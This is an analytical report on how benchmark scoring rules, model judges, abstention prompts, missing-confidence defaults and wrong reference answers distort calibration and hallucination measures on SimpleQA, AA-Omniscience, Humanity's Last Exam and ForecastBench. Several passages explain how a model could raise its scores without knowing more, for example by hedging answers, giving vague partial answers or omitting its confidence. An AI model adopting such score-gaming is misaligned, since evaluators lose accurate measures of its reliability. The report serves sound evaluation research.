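| Wrong answers graded "not attempted" | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on attempted questions | F-score | Gap on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 40% | 40% | 40 | +40 |
| 30 of 60 | 40% | 57% | 47 | +23 |
| 60 of 60 | 40% | 100% | 57 | −20 |

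The model has no more knowledge in the last row than in the first, but it now measures as underconfident instead of overconfident. Counting the approximate answers as wrong would make the gap 40 points in every row.

The F-score already encourages guessing. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of attempted and total questions, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. This threshold is lower than the 50% that Wei and colleagues give. For a model with an F-score of 40%, it is 20%. An approximate guess is even safer, because if it is wrong, the model may score no worse than if it had declined to answer.

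Wei and colleagues suggest instead subtracting points for wrong answers. With a penalty of nine points, a guess raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above 90%. But "around 100k" would also avoid this penalty, as long as it was still graded "not attempted".

Haas and colleagues still grade "around 100k" as not attempted, and they extended that grade to responses that list several guesses. Under the original instructions, a response that listed three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters was incorrect, even though one pair was right. The new instructions grade such a list as not attempted unless the model settles on one candidate. Haas and colleagues wanted to make sure that listing guesses earns no credit. Such a list earns no credit under either version, but under the new one it no longer lowers accuracy on attempted questions.

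Hedges also cause a problem when researchers group responses by meaning. *Calibration Is Not Enough* instructs the judge that does the grouping to ignore words that strengthen or weaken a claim. If the judge treats "around" as such a word, "100k" and "around 100k" go in the same group, even though SimpleQA grades them differently. The group's single confidence value then has more than one grade to be compared with.

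### Discouraging abstention

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, which affects their measured accuracy. In tests by Haas and colleagues, GPT-4o attempted 97.0% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%. GPT-4o was more accurate over all the questions (34.4% against 19.2%), but Claude Opus 4 was more accurate on the ones it attempted (54.1% against 35.5% for GPT-4o). If both models stated 80% confidence in every attempted answer, GPT-4o would be overconfident by 44.5 points and Claude Opus 4 by 25.9. Part of that difference would arise because Claude Opus 4 skipped questions that GPT-4o tried to answer.

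The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark with a prompt that discourages models from skipping questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, since August 2026 each question has come with a note that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". The note also tells models that there is no penalty for a wrong answer and asks for a single best guess. Epoch AI chose the wording after testing nine candidate instructions, and the question with no instruction, on 12 models.

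Without the note, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the note, the average across the models that Epoch AI retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI also reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score, which removes the advantage of writing "around 100k" because an answer graded as not attempted scores no higher than a wrong one.

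The same approach would help in a calibration test. If a model answers nearly every question, it can't look better calibrated just by skipping the hard ones. The added answers would include many weak guesses, but a well-calibrated model should give those low confidence. However, the test would no longer show whether a model declines when it should, and measuring that was one of SimpleQA's original aims.

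Epoch AI retired its older scores when it changed the prompt. In the September 2025 comparison by Haas and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score at 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 at 52.3 and o3 at 51.9. Those scores and the May 2026 results from Wang and colleagues predate the new prompt, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's current scores.

### Calibration under both rules

No published study seems to have measured calibration under both the significant-figure rule and the new ranges. Haas and colleagues report accuracy and F-scores but no calibration results. Chhikara tested calibration only on the original benchmark, as did Wang and colleagues.

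Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* describes an existing harness that can run both versions for a comparison, although its standard metrics don't include calibration. The documented settings use GPT-4o as the judge for the original and GPT-4.1 for the revision, so a researcher would have to use the same judge for both to isolate the effect of the rule. In a later version of Inspect Evals, the tested model grades its own answers if the user doesn't choose a judge. This could add grading errors, since Chhikara found that smaller models often misgraded responses as judges.

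A direct test would score the same numeric answers and stated confidence under each rule. The prompt should also specify how close an answer must be to count as correct. SimpleQA's confidence prompt does not, and the new ranges appear only in the reference answers, which the tested model never sees.

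## AA-Omniscience: a separate grade for imprecise answers

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail get a separate grade, which neither adds nor subtracts points. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark as a test of both what a model knows and whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge.

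The original version, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. GPT-5 generated them from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. The tested model cannot use tools. Its instructions are to give only the answer, and to admit when it doesn't know because that is better than being wrong.

A second model grades the responses. One sample question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, "to one decimal place", and the reference answer is 24.8.

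| Grade | When it applies | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response contains the reference answer or an equivalent | "24.8" | +1 |
| Partially correct | The response is accurate and nearly complete, but at the wrong level of detail | "25" | 0 |
| Incorrect | The response contradicts the reference or differs in meaning | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | −1 |
| Not attempted | The model gives no answer | "I'm not certain of the exact value" | 0 |

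If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains from a questions, the three main measures are:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and zero means the model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, imprecise answers and abstentions.

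### Abstention as evidence of calibration

Artificial Analysis infers calibration from the model's choice to answer or abstain, so the model doesn't have to express its uncertainty as a number. This tests something users care about, but the choice shows only whether the model's confidence was above some unknown threshold.

Under the index, an answer raises the expected score if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Without partial answers, the threshold is 50% confidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the threshold to one third. The prompt includes neither the penalty nor the threshold, so a model has to answer or abstain without that information.

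A perfectly calibrated model can therefore score well or badly. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in its answers to 50 questions and 30% in its answers to another 50, and both figures match its accuracy. The table shows its score if it answers all 100 questions and if it answers only the first 50.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
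| All 100 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| The 50 with 80% confidence | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 17% |

The model's confidence is equally accurate in both rows, and only how often it guesses differs. Scores can also be the same when calibration differs. If a model had 95% confidence in the first group and skipped the second, it would be 15 points overconfident, but its scores would match those in the second row.

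In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the items, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama abstained more often, which makes it safer to use but doesn't show which model would state more accurate probabilities.

A model can also abstain more or less often and still get almost the same overall score. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

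An abstention can also contain false information. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Its researchers read 64 abstentions and found false claims about related subjects in 11 of them (17%). AA-Omniscience's grading prompt has a similar weakness. In one of its examples, a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the prompt grades the response as not attempted, so the model isn't penalized for suggesting Goldman.

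### Conflicting examples in the grading prompt

The grading prompt reuses SimpleQA's rule that a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, and it adds worked examples. The table compares four of these examples with the coke question from the paper, ordered by distance from the reference.

| Reference | Answer | Difference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100.2 million | 0.2% | Correct |
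| 28 (in millions) | 28.1 million | 0.4% | Partially correct |
| 24.8 | 25 | 0.8% | Partially correct |
| 1.73 m | 1.75 | 1.2% | Correct |
| Version 1.5.0 | 1.5 | Not applicable | Incorrect |

The first two examples conflict. Both answers are company earnings given to one more decimal place than the reference, and both round to it. The prompt grades 100.2 million as correct because it is correct to the last significant figure, but grades 28.1 million as partially correct because it "provides more detail than is required". If the company did earn 28.1 million, the model loses a point because its answer is more precise than the reference.

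The height example conflicts with the significant-figure rule, as it does in SimpleQA. It gives full credit to an answer that is further from its reference, in percentage terms, than "25" is from 24.8. Read strictly, the rule would make "25" incorrect rather than partially correct.

The grade for the version number is easier to defend. The prompt requires identifiers to match exactly, and the question asked for the form x.y.z. But the prompt's explanation describes "1.5" as "correct but incomplete", which is close to its definition of a partial answer. The model loses a point if the grader applies the exact-match rule and scores zero if the grader applies the definition of a partial answer.

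These conflicts don't necessarily make the overall score unstable. When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each, the index barely changed. But repeated runs measure only random variation, so they would not reveal an error that the grader makes every time it resolves a conflict.

### Moving ten partial answers

How partial answers are graded can change the results considerably. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gives 40 correct, 40 incorrect and 10 partially correct answers, abstaining on the other 10. Its index is 0 and its hallucination rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%.

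The next table shows how the results change if a benchmark counts partial answers as wrong or right instead of grading them separately. It includes a simpler measure from *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), also called "hallucination rate", which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions. The last column assumes the model states 70% confidence in every answer it gives. When partial answers have a separate grade, the confidence gap excludes them.

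| Partial answers | Index | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate grade | 0 | 67% | 40% | +20 |
| Counted as wrong | −10 | 83% | 50% | +26 |
| Counted as right | +10 | 80% | 40% | +14 |

The index and the confidence gap each move in opposite directions under the two changes, as expected, but the hallucination rate rises under both. Counting the partial answers as wrong adds 10 to the numerator, giving 50 out of 60. Counting them as right leaves 40 wrong answers but removes 10 responses from the denominator, giving 40 out of 50.

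Partial answers lower the hallucination rate because they count as failures but not as hallucinations. A more generous grader, which marks some of them correct, can therefore make a model seem more prone to hallucination even though it gave no more wrong answers. The measure that divides by all questions doesn't have this problem.

The definition of the hallucination rate also varies. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes it as wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions, without mentioning partial answers. Taken literally, this would give 80% in the example, while the paper's formula gives 67%.

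### From the launch to version 1.1

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, both at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26% but answered 16% of the questions correctly.

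The top score rose quickly. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, mainly because of its higher accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, later led with 33 in Artificial Analysis' results. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was first with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate at that time, 1%, and probably abstained from most questions.

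The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, then added new ones and corrected some of the rest. The Omniscience Index is now called the Net Score. Accuracy and the hallucination rate keep their names, and the four grades are the same. Most models score lower on the new questions, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

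Artificial Analysis has changed the grader twice. It first used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives. It switched to Gemini 3 Flash during the first half of 2026 and to GPT-5.6 Luna in August. The company reports checking GPT-5.6 Luna against human judgment on two other benchmarks, but both mark answers only as right or wrong, so these checks don't test how it grades partial answers. Because of the conflicting examples, it could grade differently from the earlier models.

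Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a Net Score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Among the leading models, Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but also far fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 has a Net Score of 46 and 68% accuracy, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its Net Score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. These shares are calculated here from the published scores. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had a similar profile to Fable 5.1. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it led the index but ranked 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

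More than a third of Carbon's responses were therefore either partial answers or abstentions, but the three measures don't show how many there were of each. Counting partial answers as wrong could change the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 is only 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, so their order would reverse if Opus's rate of partial answers were more than 2 percentage points higher than Fable's.

Other testers may not use the partial grade. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists only correct, incorrect and uncertain as grades for the company's factual benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience. A grader would have to give a response of "25" one of these three grades, and the worked example shows that the choice could move a net score by several points.

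### Honest imprecision or a way to avoid penalties?

There is a good case for a neutral grade. An answer of "25" is less than 1% away from 24.8, so calling it a hallucination like "28.0" would be misleading. If both answers lost a point, the scoring would not favor "25" over an invented decimal when a model has only the rough figure.

However, the grade does not reward the rough figure. Suppose a model is sure that the heating value rounds to 25 but gives 24.8 only a 30% chance of being the exact answer. Answering "24.8" has an expected score of −0.4 points, while "25" and "I don't know" both score zero. If there is any chance that 25 is also wrong, abstaining is better. A model trained to maximise the index would therefore learn to withhold rough figures that many users would find helpful. Giving coarse answers some credit would change that incentive.

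For the same reason, a vague answer scores no better than an abstention. If the model in the earlier example made 20 of its 40 wrong answers vague enough to count as partially correct, its index would rise from 0 to 20 and its hallucination rate would fall from 67% to 33%. Abstaining from those 20 questions would have the same effect. But the user learns from an abstention that the model doesn't know the answer. Since the model must give only its answer, a user who sees "25" can't tell whether it rounded because it was uncertain or ignored the instruction to give a decimal.

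The prompt requires a partial answer to be "nearly complete", which limits how vague it can be. It has no example of a range, such as "between 20 and 30", or of a hedged number, such as "around 25", so the grader has to decide how much vagueness to allow.

If researchers added stated confidence to the benchmark, they would have to mark imprecise answers right or wrong, because each confidence value needs an outcome to compare it with. The wording of the question would help them decide. When it asks for one decimal place, 80% confidence should refer to an answer with that precision, so "25" should count as wrong. "28.1 million" gets the same neutral grade, but it should count as right because it is too detailed rather than too coarse.

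## Humanity's Last Exam: stated confidence, a model as judge and flawed reference answers

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Unlike AA-Omniscience, it requires models to give their confidence as a number, and its public leaderboard shows a calibration error next to most accuracy scores.

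Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* from nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice with at least five options, and the rest need a short, exact answer. A short-answer question qualified only if every leading model they tried got it wrong.

### One judge for the answer and the confidence

The prompt requests an explanation, an answer and a confidence score "between 0% and 100% for your answer". It doesn't specify how close a numerical answer must be to count as correct.

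A judge, o3-mini, then receives the question, the response and the reference answer. It fills in a form with the answer it extracted, its reasoning, a verdict of yes or no, and the confidence stated in the response. The judge therefore replaces the extraction rule, the comparison rule and the software that reads the confidence. This avoids most of the format failures that distorted the mathematics scores, because a judge can find an answer that isn't in a box or a fixed closing sentence. But the judge has the reference answer while it extracts, which can bias the answer it extracts.

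The judge's prompt allows answers "within a small margin of error for numerical problems" but doesn't define "small". The next sentence requires the judge to reject an answer for any "inconsistency, ambiguity, non-equivalency". A judge could therefore either accept or reject 25 when the reference answer is 24.8.

Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, warns that different judge models and prompts could produce small differences on "edge cases (eg. acceptable precision)", and encourages testers to document which judge model and prompt they used. Other harnesses use different grading rules. Hazy Research's *hle*, for example, gives empty responses a third grade, "not attempted". Some benchmarks average the grades of several judges to depend less on any one of them.

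### The last group of answers

Phan and colleagues compute the RMS calibration error with existing code, which sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of 100. HLE's 2,500 answers make 25 groups, which are small enough to leave some random error. If a perfectly calibrated model states 50% confidence in 100 answers, the number it gets right will typically be about 5 away from 50, so its measured calibration error would still be around 5 points.

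A public copy of the code, in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, also has a flaw. Its loop stops one group early, so the sum leaves out the most confident group.

HLE's published results suggest that its own code also leaves out some answers. When the calculation includes every answer, the RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. But *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a calibration error of 83 for OpenAI's o1, whose average confidence of 93% and accuracy of 8.0% are about 85 points apart. If the error were 85 in every group, leaving out one of 25 groups would lower the result to 83. The paper's calibration errors for o3-mini and o4-mini are also smaller than the gaps between those models' confidence and accuracy.

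On the full benchmark, the flaw makes overconfident models look slightly better calibrated than they are. The flaw matters more for small samples. With 100 to 199 answers there is only one group, and the public code returns a calibration error of zero whatever the model's confidence.

### A missing confidence becomes 100%

The judge prompt also has a default for missing confidence scores: "Put 100 if there is no confidence score available." Wang and colleagues used the same default for SimpleQA, and designers of forecasting benchmarks face a similar choice when a model gives no forecast.

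If 10% of responses have no confidence score, the default of 100% raises average confidence by a tenth of the gap between 100% and the average of the scores that could be read. An average of 93% rises by only 0.7 points, but an average of 55% rises by 4.5, so the default inflates average confidence most for models that express more doubt.

Its effect on the RMS calibration error can be much larger. Suppose a model states 50% confidence in 2,250 answers and gets half of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated on those. The other 250 responses have no confidence score. The table shows the results if half of those 250 responses are correct, and if none of them contains an answer because the model reached its length limit. The calculation ignores random variation and includes all 25 groups.

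| Treatment of the 250 responses | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence gap | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Enter 100%, half are right | 50% | 55% | +5 | 15 |
| Enter 100%, none has an answer | 45% | 55% | +10 | 30 |

In the last row, the model has a calibration error of 30 points even though it was never overconfident in an answer it gave.

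One argument for a high default is that if the harness left these responses out, a model could improve its score by omitting its confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong. Another is that a reader may take an answer without stated doubt as certain. But a cut-off response expresses no confidence, so a benchmark should at least publish the number of missing values alongside the calibration error.

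Software errors can also affect the confidence values. The Inspect Evals version of HLE, described in UK Government BEIS's *Humanity’s Last Exam*, uses the same judge prompt and default. Until December 2025, it stored confidence in a field that Inspect did not combine across repeated runs, so the calibration error metric did not work correctly for those runs.

### Could grading errors explain the early results?

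In the first results, most models had accuracy below 10% and calibration error above 80%. Scores have since risen a great deal. The table compares two early results with four from Scale Labs' leaderboard in November 2026. The model names for three of the four come from Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much a judge would inflate the confidence gap if it rejected 14% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based mathematics graders rejected 14% of right answers on average.

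| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 0.4 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 7.6 |
| Highest score on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 | 8.9 |

False rejections could not have produced the early finding. With an average confidence of 93%, o1 would have needed a true accuracy of 93% to have no gap between the two. The judge would then have had to reject 91% of o1's right answers to produce the measured accuracy of 8%. The default of 100% for responses without a confidence score can't explain the result either. About 92% of o1's responses would have had to lack a score for its readable confidence to average 8%.

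False acceptances were the greater risk at such low scores. If the judge had accepted 5% of wrong answers, those errors would have made up more than half of o1's measured accuracy and hidden part of its overconfidence.

The choice of questions contributed to the finding. Even a calibrated model gets 20% of its answers wrong when it is 80% confident, and a benchmark made up only of those mistakes would show 80 points of overconfidence. Phan and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 to filter the questions, then included all four in the first results. But Grok 2, which was not used as a filter, also had a calibration error of 87, so the problem was not limited to the filter models.

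Grading errors matter more now. The second-highest model on the leaderboard has 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 20, so its confidence gap can't be much more than 20 points. The same 14% rejection rate would add 7.6 points to that gap, more than a third of the maximum. The third-highest, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has almost the same accuracy but a calibration error of 51. The judge's treatment of borderline answers is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

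### Was o3 better calibrated or just less confident?

In April 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's new models o3 and o4-mini had much lower calibration errors than earlier models. To test whether the new models' stated confidence was informative, they replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100 and recomputed the error.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Calibration error with random confidence |
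|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |

o3 did no better than random numbers, within the margin of error, and the other three did worse. o3's confidence was spread almost evenly across the scale, and its answers were not clearly more accurate when its confidence was higher. On a benchmark where most answers are wrong, a model can lower its calibration error just by stating less confidence. If o3 had stated 20% every time, its error would have been about 4 points, from random variation alone, but its confidence would have been no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

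The researchers then ran the same test on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. o3 scored 96.7% with an average confidence of 84%, so it was about 13 points underconfident. Its calibration error was 24, much larger than that gap, because the RMS formula gives extra weight to the groups with very low confidence. o4-mini had an average confidence of 99% and a calibration error of 3.

Han and colleagues attribute some of the remaining mistakes on GSM8K to faulty labels or errors by the judge. If that explained all of o3's apparent mistakes, its true accuracy would be 100% and it would be 16 points underconfident. For o1, which stated 100% confidence and scored 96.4%, the same correction would remove the whole gap between confidence and accuracy. Entering 100% for missing confidence values, the default, has the opposite effect on an easy benchmark, where it makes an underconfident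 model look better calibrated.

A small change to the prompt had a larger effect than these errors could have. When the researchers also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, its average confidence on GSM8K rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9. Its accuracy barely changed, and it still did not explain its confidence. o3's confidence fell from 84% on GSM8K to 55% on HLE, so it partly reflected which benchmark was harder, but it barely distinguished right HLE answers from wrong ones.

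### When the reference answer is wrong

The errors described so far arise when a grader compares an answer with a correct reference. If the reference is wrong, even a perfect judge will reject the right answer. A better judge, a clearer tolerance or an average over several judges won't fix this, because someone who knows the subject has to correct the reference.

One HLE question is about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the original reference answer was "less than 1" because of small numerical differences between hardware computations. A model that answers "1" with 95% confidence is 95 points overconfident by the original reference and 5 points underconfident by the corrected one.

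A wrong reference can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct. This is rare on free-form questions, because the model would have to make the same mistake as the question's author. It is more likely on multiple-choice questions, where a guess can match the wrong reference by chance.

HLE's selection process tends to concentrate these errors. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers, and models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes the questions that models solve, which leaves 190 sound ones. It also keeps all 50 flawed questions, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the wrong reference. The share of flawed questions rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers can remove some of them, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

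After two rounds of audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions or answers. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. Disagreement doesn't prove an error, because one reviewer may know of a decades-old paper that settles the question when others don't. Phan and colleagues argue that several reviewers are necessary for this reason.

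### Correcting the questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions. The researchers work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models.

In the first stage, outside experts checked each question, reference answer and worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times to show where their answers differed from the reference. Internal experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged.

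In the second stage, two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, without changing what they were meant to test. Models suggested further corrections, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or the answer depends on unstated assumptions.

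Some revisions change only the worked solution, so they don't affect the score. The table shows results for text-only questions before and after the corrections, averaged over five responses per question. The last two columns cover only the questions where the researchers changed the question itself or the reference answer.

| Model | Accuracy, all | Calibration error, all | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
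|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gain in accuracy as 7 to 10 points on all questions and 30 to 40 on the flawed ones, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 points overall. Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points, about as much as one would expect if only accuracy had changed, and the models' average confidence across all questions did hardly move. Much of the overconfidence that disappeared therefore came from flaws in the benchmark. But even after the corrections, every model in the table had a calibration error of at least 32.

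The results combine two kinds of correction. When only the reference answer changes, the model's existing response can be re-scored, but a changed question requires a new response. In some subjects, wrong reference answers seem to have been more common than flawed questions. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first stage, more than 92% had a valid problem statement, but about 37% had an invalid answer.

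### Were the corrections right?

Some of the improvement could come from the correction process. The models that suggested repairs saw earlier model responses, so a new reference may sometimes repeat a mistake that models commonly make. Such an error would make models look less overconfident than they are. The process does not appear to have favoured Alibaba's own model, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall, about the same as its competitors.

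The corrected questions are easier for both models than the unchanged ones. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the corrected questions and 10.0 on the full set, so the corrected questions make up about 26% of the total. That share implies that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged questions, compared with 52% on the corrected ones. For Grok 4.1, the figures are about 24% and 43%.

This could mean that the corrections lean towards answers that models tend to give, but the original filter would have the same effect. A question with a correct reference answer had to be hard to get into HLE. An easy question could also get in if its reference was wrong, because models that answered it correctly were marked wrong. Correcting the reference leaves an easy question in a hard benchmark. Independent experts could distinguish between the two explanations by checking a sample of the new references without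 seeing any model's answer.

### Does low confidence reveal a flawed question?

After Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty problem statements, every model's average confidence rose, by 1.8 to 11.1 points. They suggest that low confidence could help identify flawed questions.

This is plausible if the question is ambiguous or lacks a necessary condition, because the model can notice the problem. But a model never sees the reference answer, so an error there can't lower its confidence. The warning sign of a wrong reference answer is that several strong models give the same answer with high confidence and the benchmark marks them all wrong. An auditor who looked only at low-confidence questions would miss these cases, which make models look the most overconfident.

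Models can be highly confident and still wrong, since they may share a misconception. Zhai and colleagues treat agreement among models as a reason for experts to look again, and let the experts decide.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

Errors in the references also limit how well any model can score. If 15% of the references are wrong, a perfect model that never matches them will score 85%, and if it states 100% confidence, it will look 15 points overconfident. Training it to reduce this apparent overconfidence would teach it to state less confidence in correct answers.

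The Center for AI Safety maintains a revised version, HLE-Rolling, so that researchers can switch when models approach this limit. According to Scale Labs, the September 17, 2026 version follows a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. It also replaces some easy questions with harder ones that the organisers had held back. As with SimpleQA Verified, the review and the harder questions tend to move the confidence gap in opposite directions, so comparing calibration errors on HLE and HLE-Rolling would require using only the questions they share.

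HLE-Diamond is a smaller, refined set with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, of which 272 include an image. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists it as a current benchmark and the original HLE as a legacy one. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the company's overall index of model ability. Each model gets one attempt per question without tools, and a second model checks whether its answer matches the reference. Artificial Analysis scores only accuracy, so its HLE-Diamond results don't show whether cleaner questions have made the leading models look better calibrated.

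## Forecasting benchmarks: missing forecasts, matched answers and numeric outcomes

A forecasting benchmark consists of questions about events whose outcome the model can't know when it answers. The reference answer is known only later, when the question "resolves". In many of these benchmarks the probability is the whole answer, so if the software can't read it, there is nothing to score. HLE substitutes 100% for a missing confidence score. Forecasting benchmarks use other substitutes, which can make a model look better calibrated by one measure and worse by another.

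This section compares three forecast formats. ForecastBench collects a probability for each yes-or-no question. OpenForecaster, a model trained to forecast, writes a short answer and the probability that the answer is right. In tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, AI systems spread their probability over all possible values of a number.

### Reading a probability from the response

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where a crowd has already estimated the probability. Dataset questions come from regularly updated records such as temperatures, share prices and counts of protests.

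Under the simplest ForecastBench prompt, a model must give a number between 0 and 1 "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES". If it can't answer, it must give the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen, so a possible refusal becomes a forecast. Longer prompts let the model reason first and then give its final number between asterisks, as in \*0.95\*. The asterisks separate this number from other probabilities in the reasoning. With one prompt, the model has to give a base rate, an initial probability, an odds ratio and a second probability before the final one, so a rule that took the first number would often extract the wrong one. To avoid cutting responses off, Karger and colleagues set the length limit at 1,300 tokens after finding that the longest responses had about 1,250.

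Confusing decimals with percentages can also distort scores. ForecastBench asks models for a decimal, while Metaculus tells its own bots to end their answers with "Probability: ZZ%". If a bot wrote 0.95 there and the software read it as 0.95%, a confident "yes" would become a confident "no". If the event happened, the Brier score for that question would be 0.98 instead of 0.0025. To prevent this mistake, ForecastBench's survey for human forecasters includes a note that 1 means 1% and 10 means 10%.

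### What replaces a missing forecast

The original ForecastBench rules replace a missing forecast on a dataset question with 50%, and one on a market question with the crowd's forecast on the day forecasts were due. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the market rule may look too generous, but they did not want to give an advantage to teams that copied prices from the market websites. They report that the top models gave valid forecasts on every question, so the rules did not affect those models' scores.

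To see how a substitute forecast affects calibration, suppose a model forecasts a 95% chance of "yes" on 100 questions and 80 of them resolve "yes", so it is 15 points overconfident. The software then loses 20 of the forecasts at random, and 16 of those 20 questions resolve "yes". The table compares four ways to treat the lost forecasts.

| Treatment of the 20 missing forecasts | Average forecast | Confidence gap | Brier score | ECE |
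|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 95% | +15 | 0.1825 | 0.15 |
| Enter 50% | 86% | +6 | 0.196 | 0.18 |
| Enter a crowd forecast of 80% | 92% | +12 | 0.178 | 0.12 |
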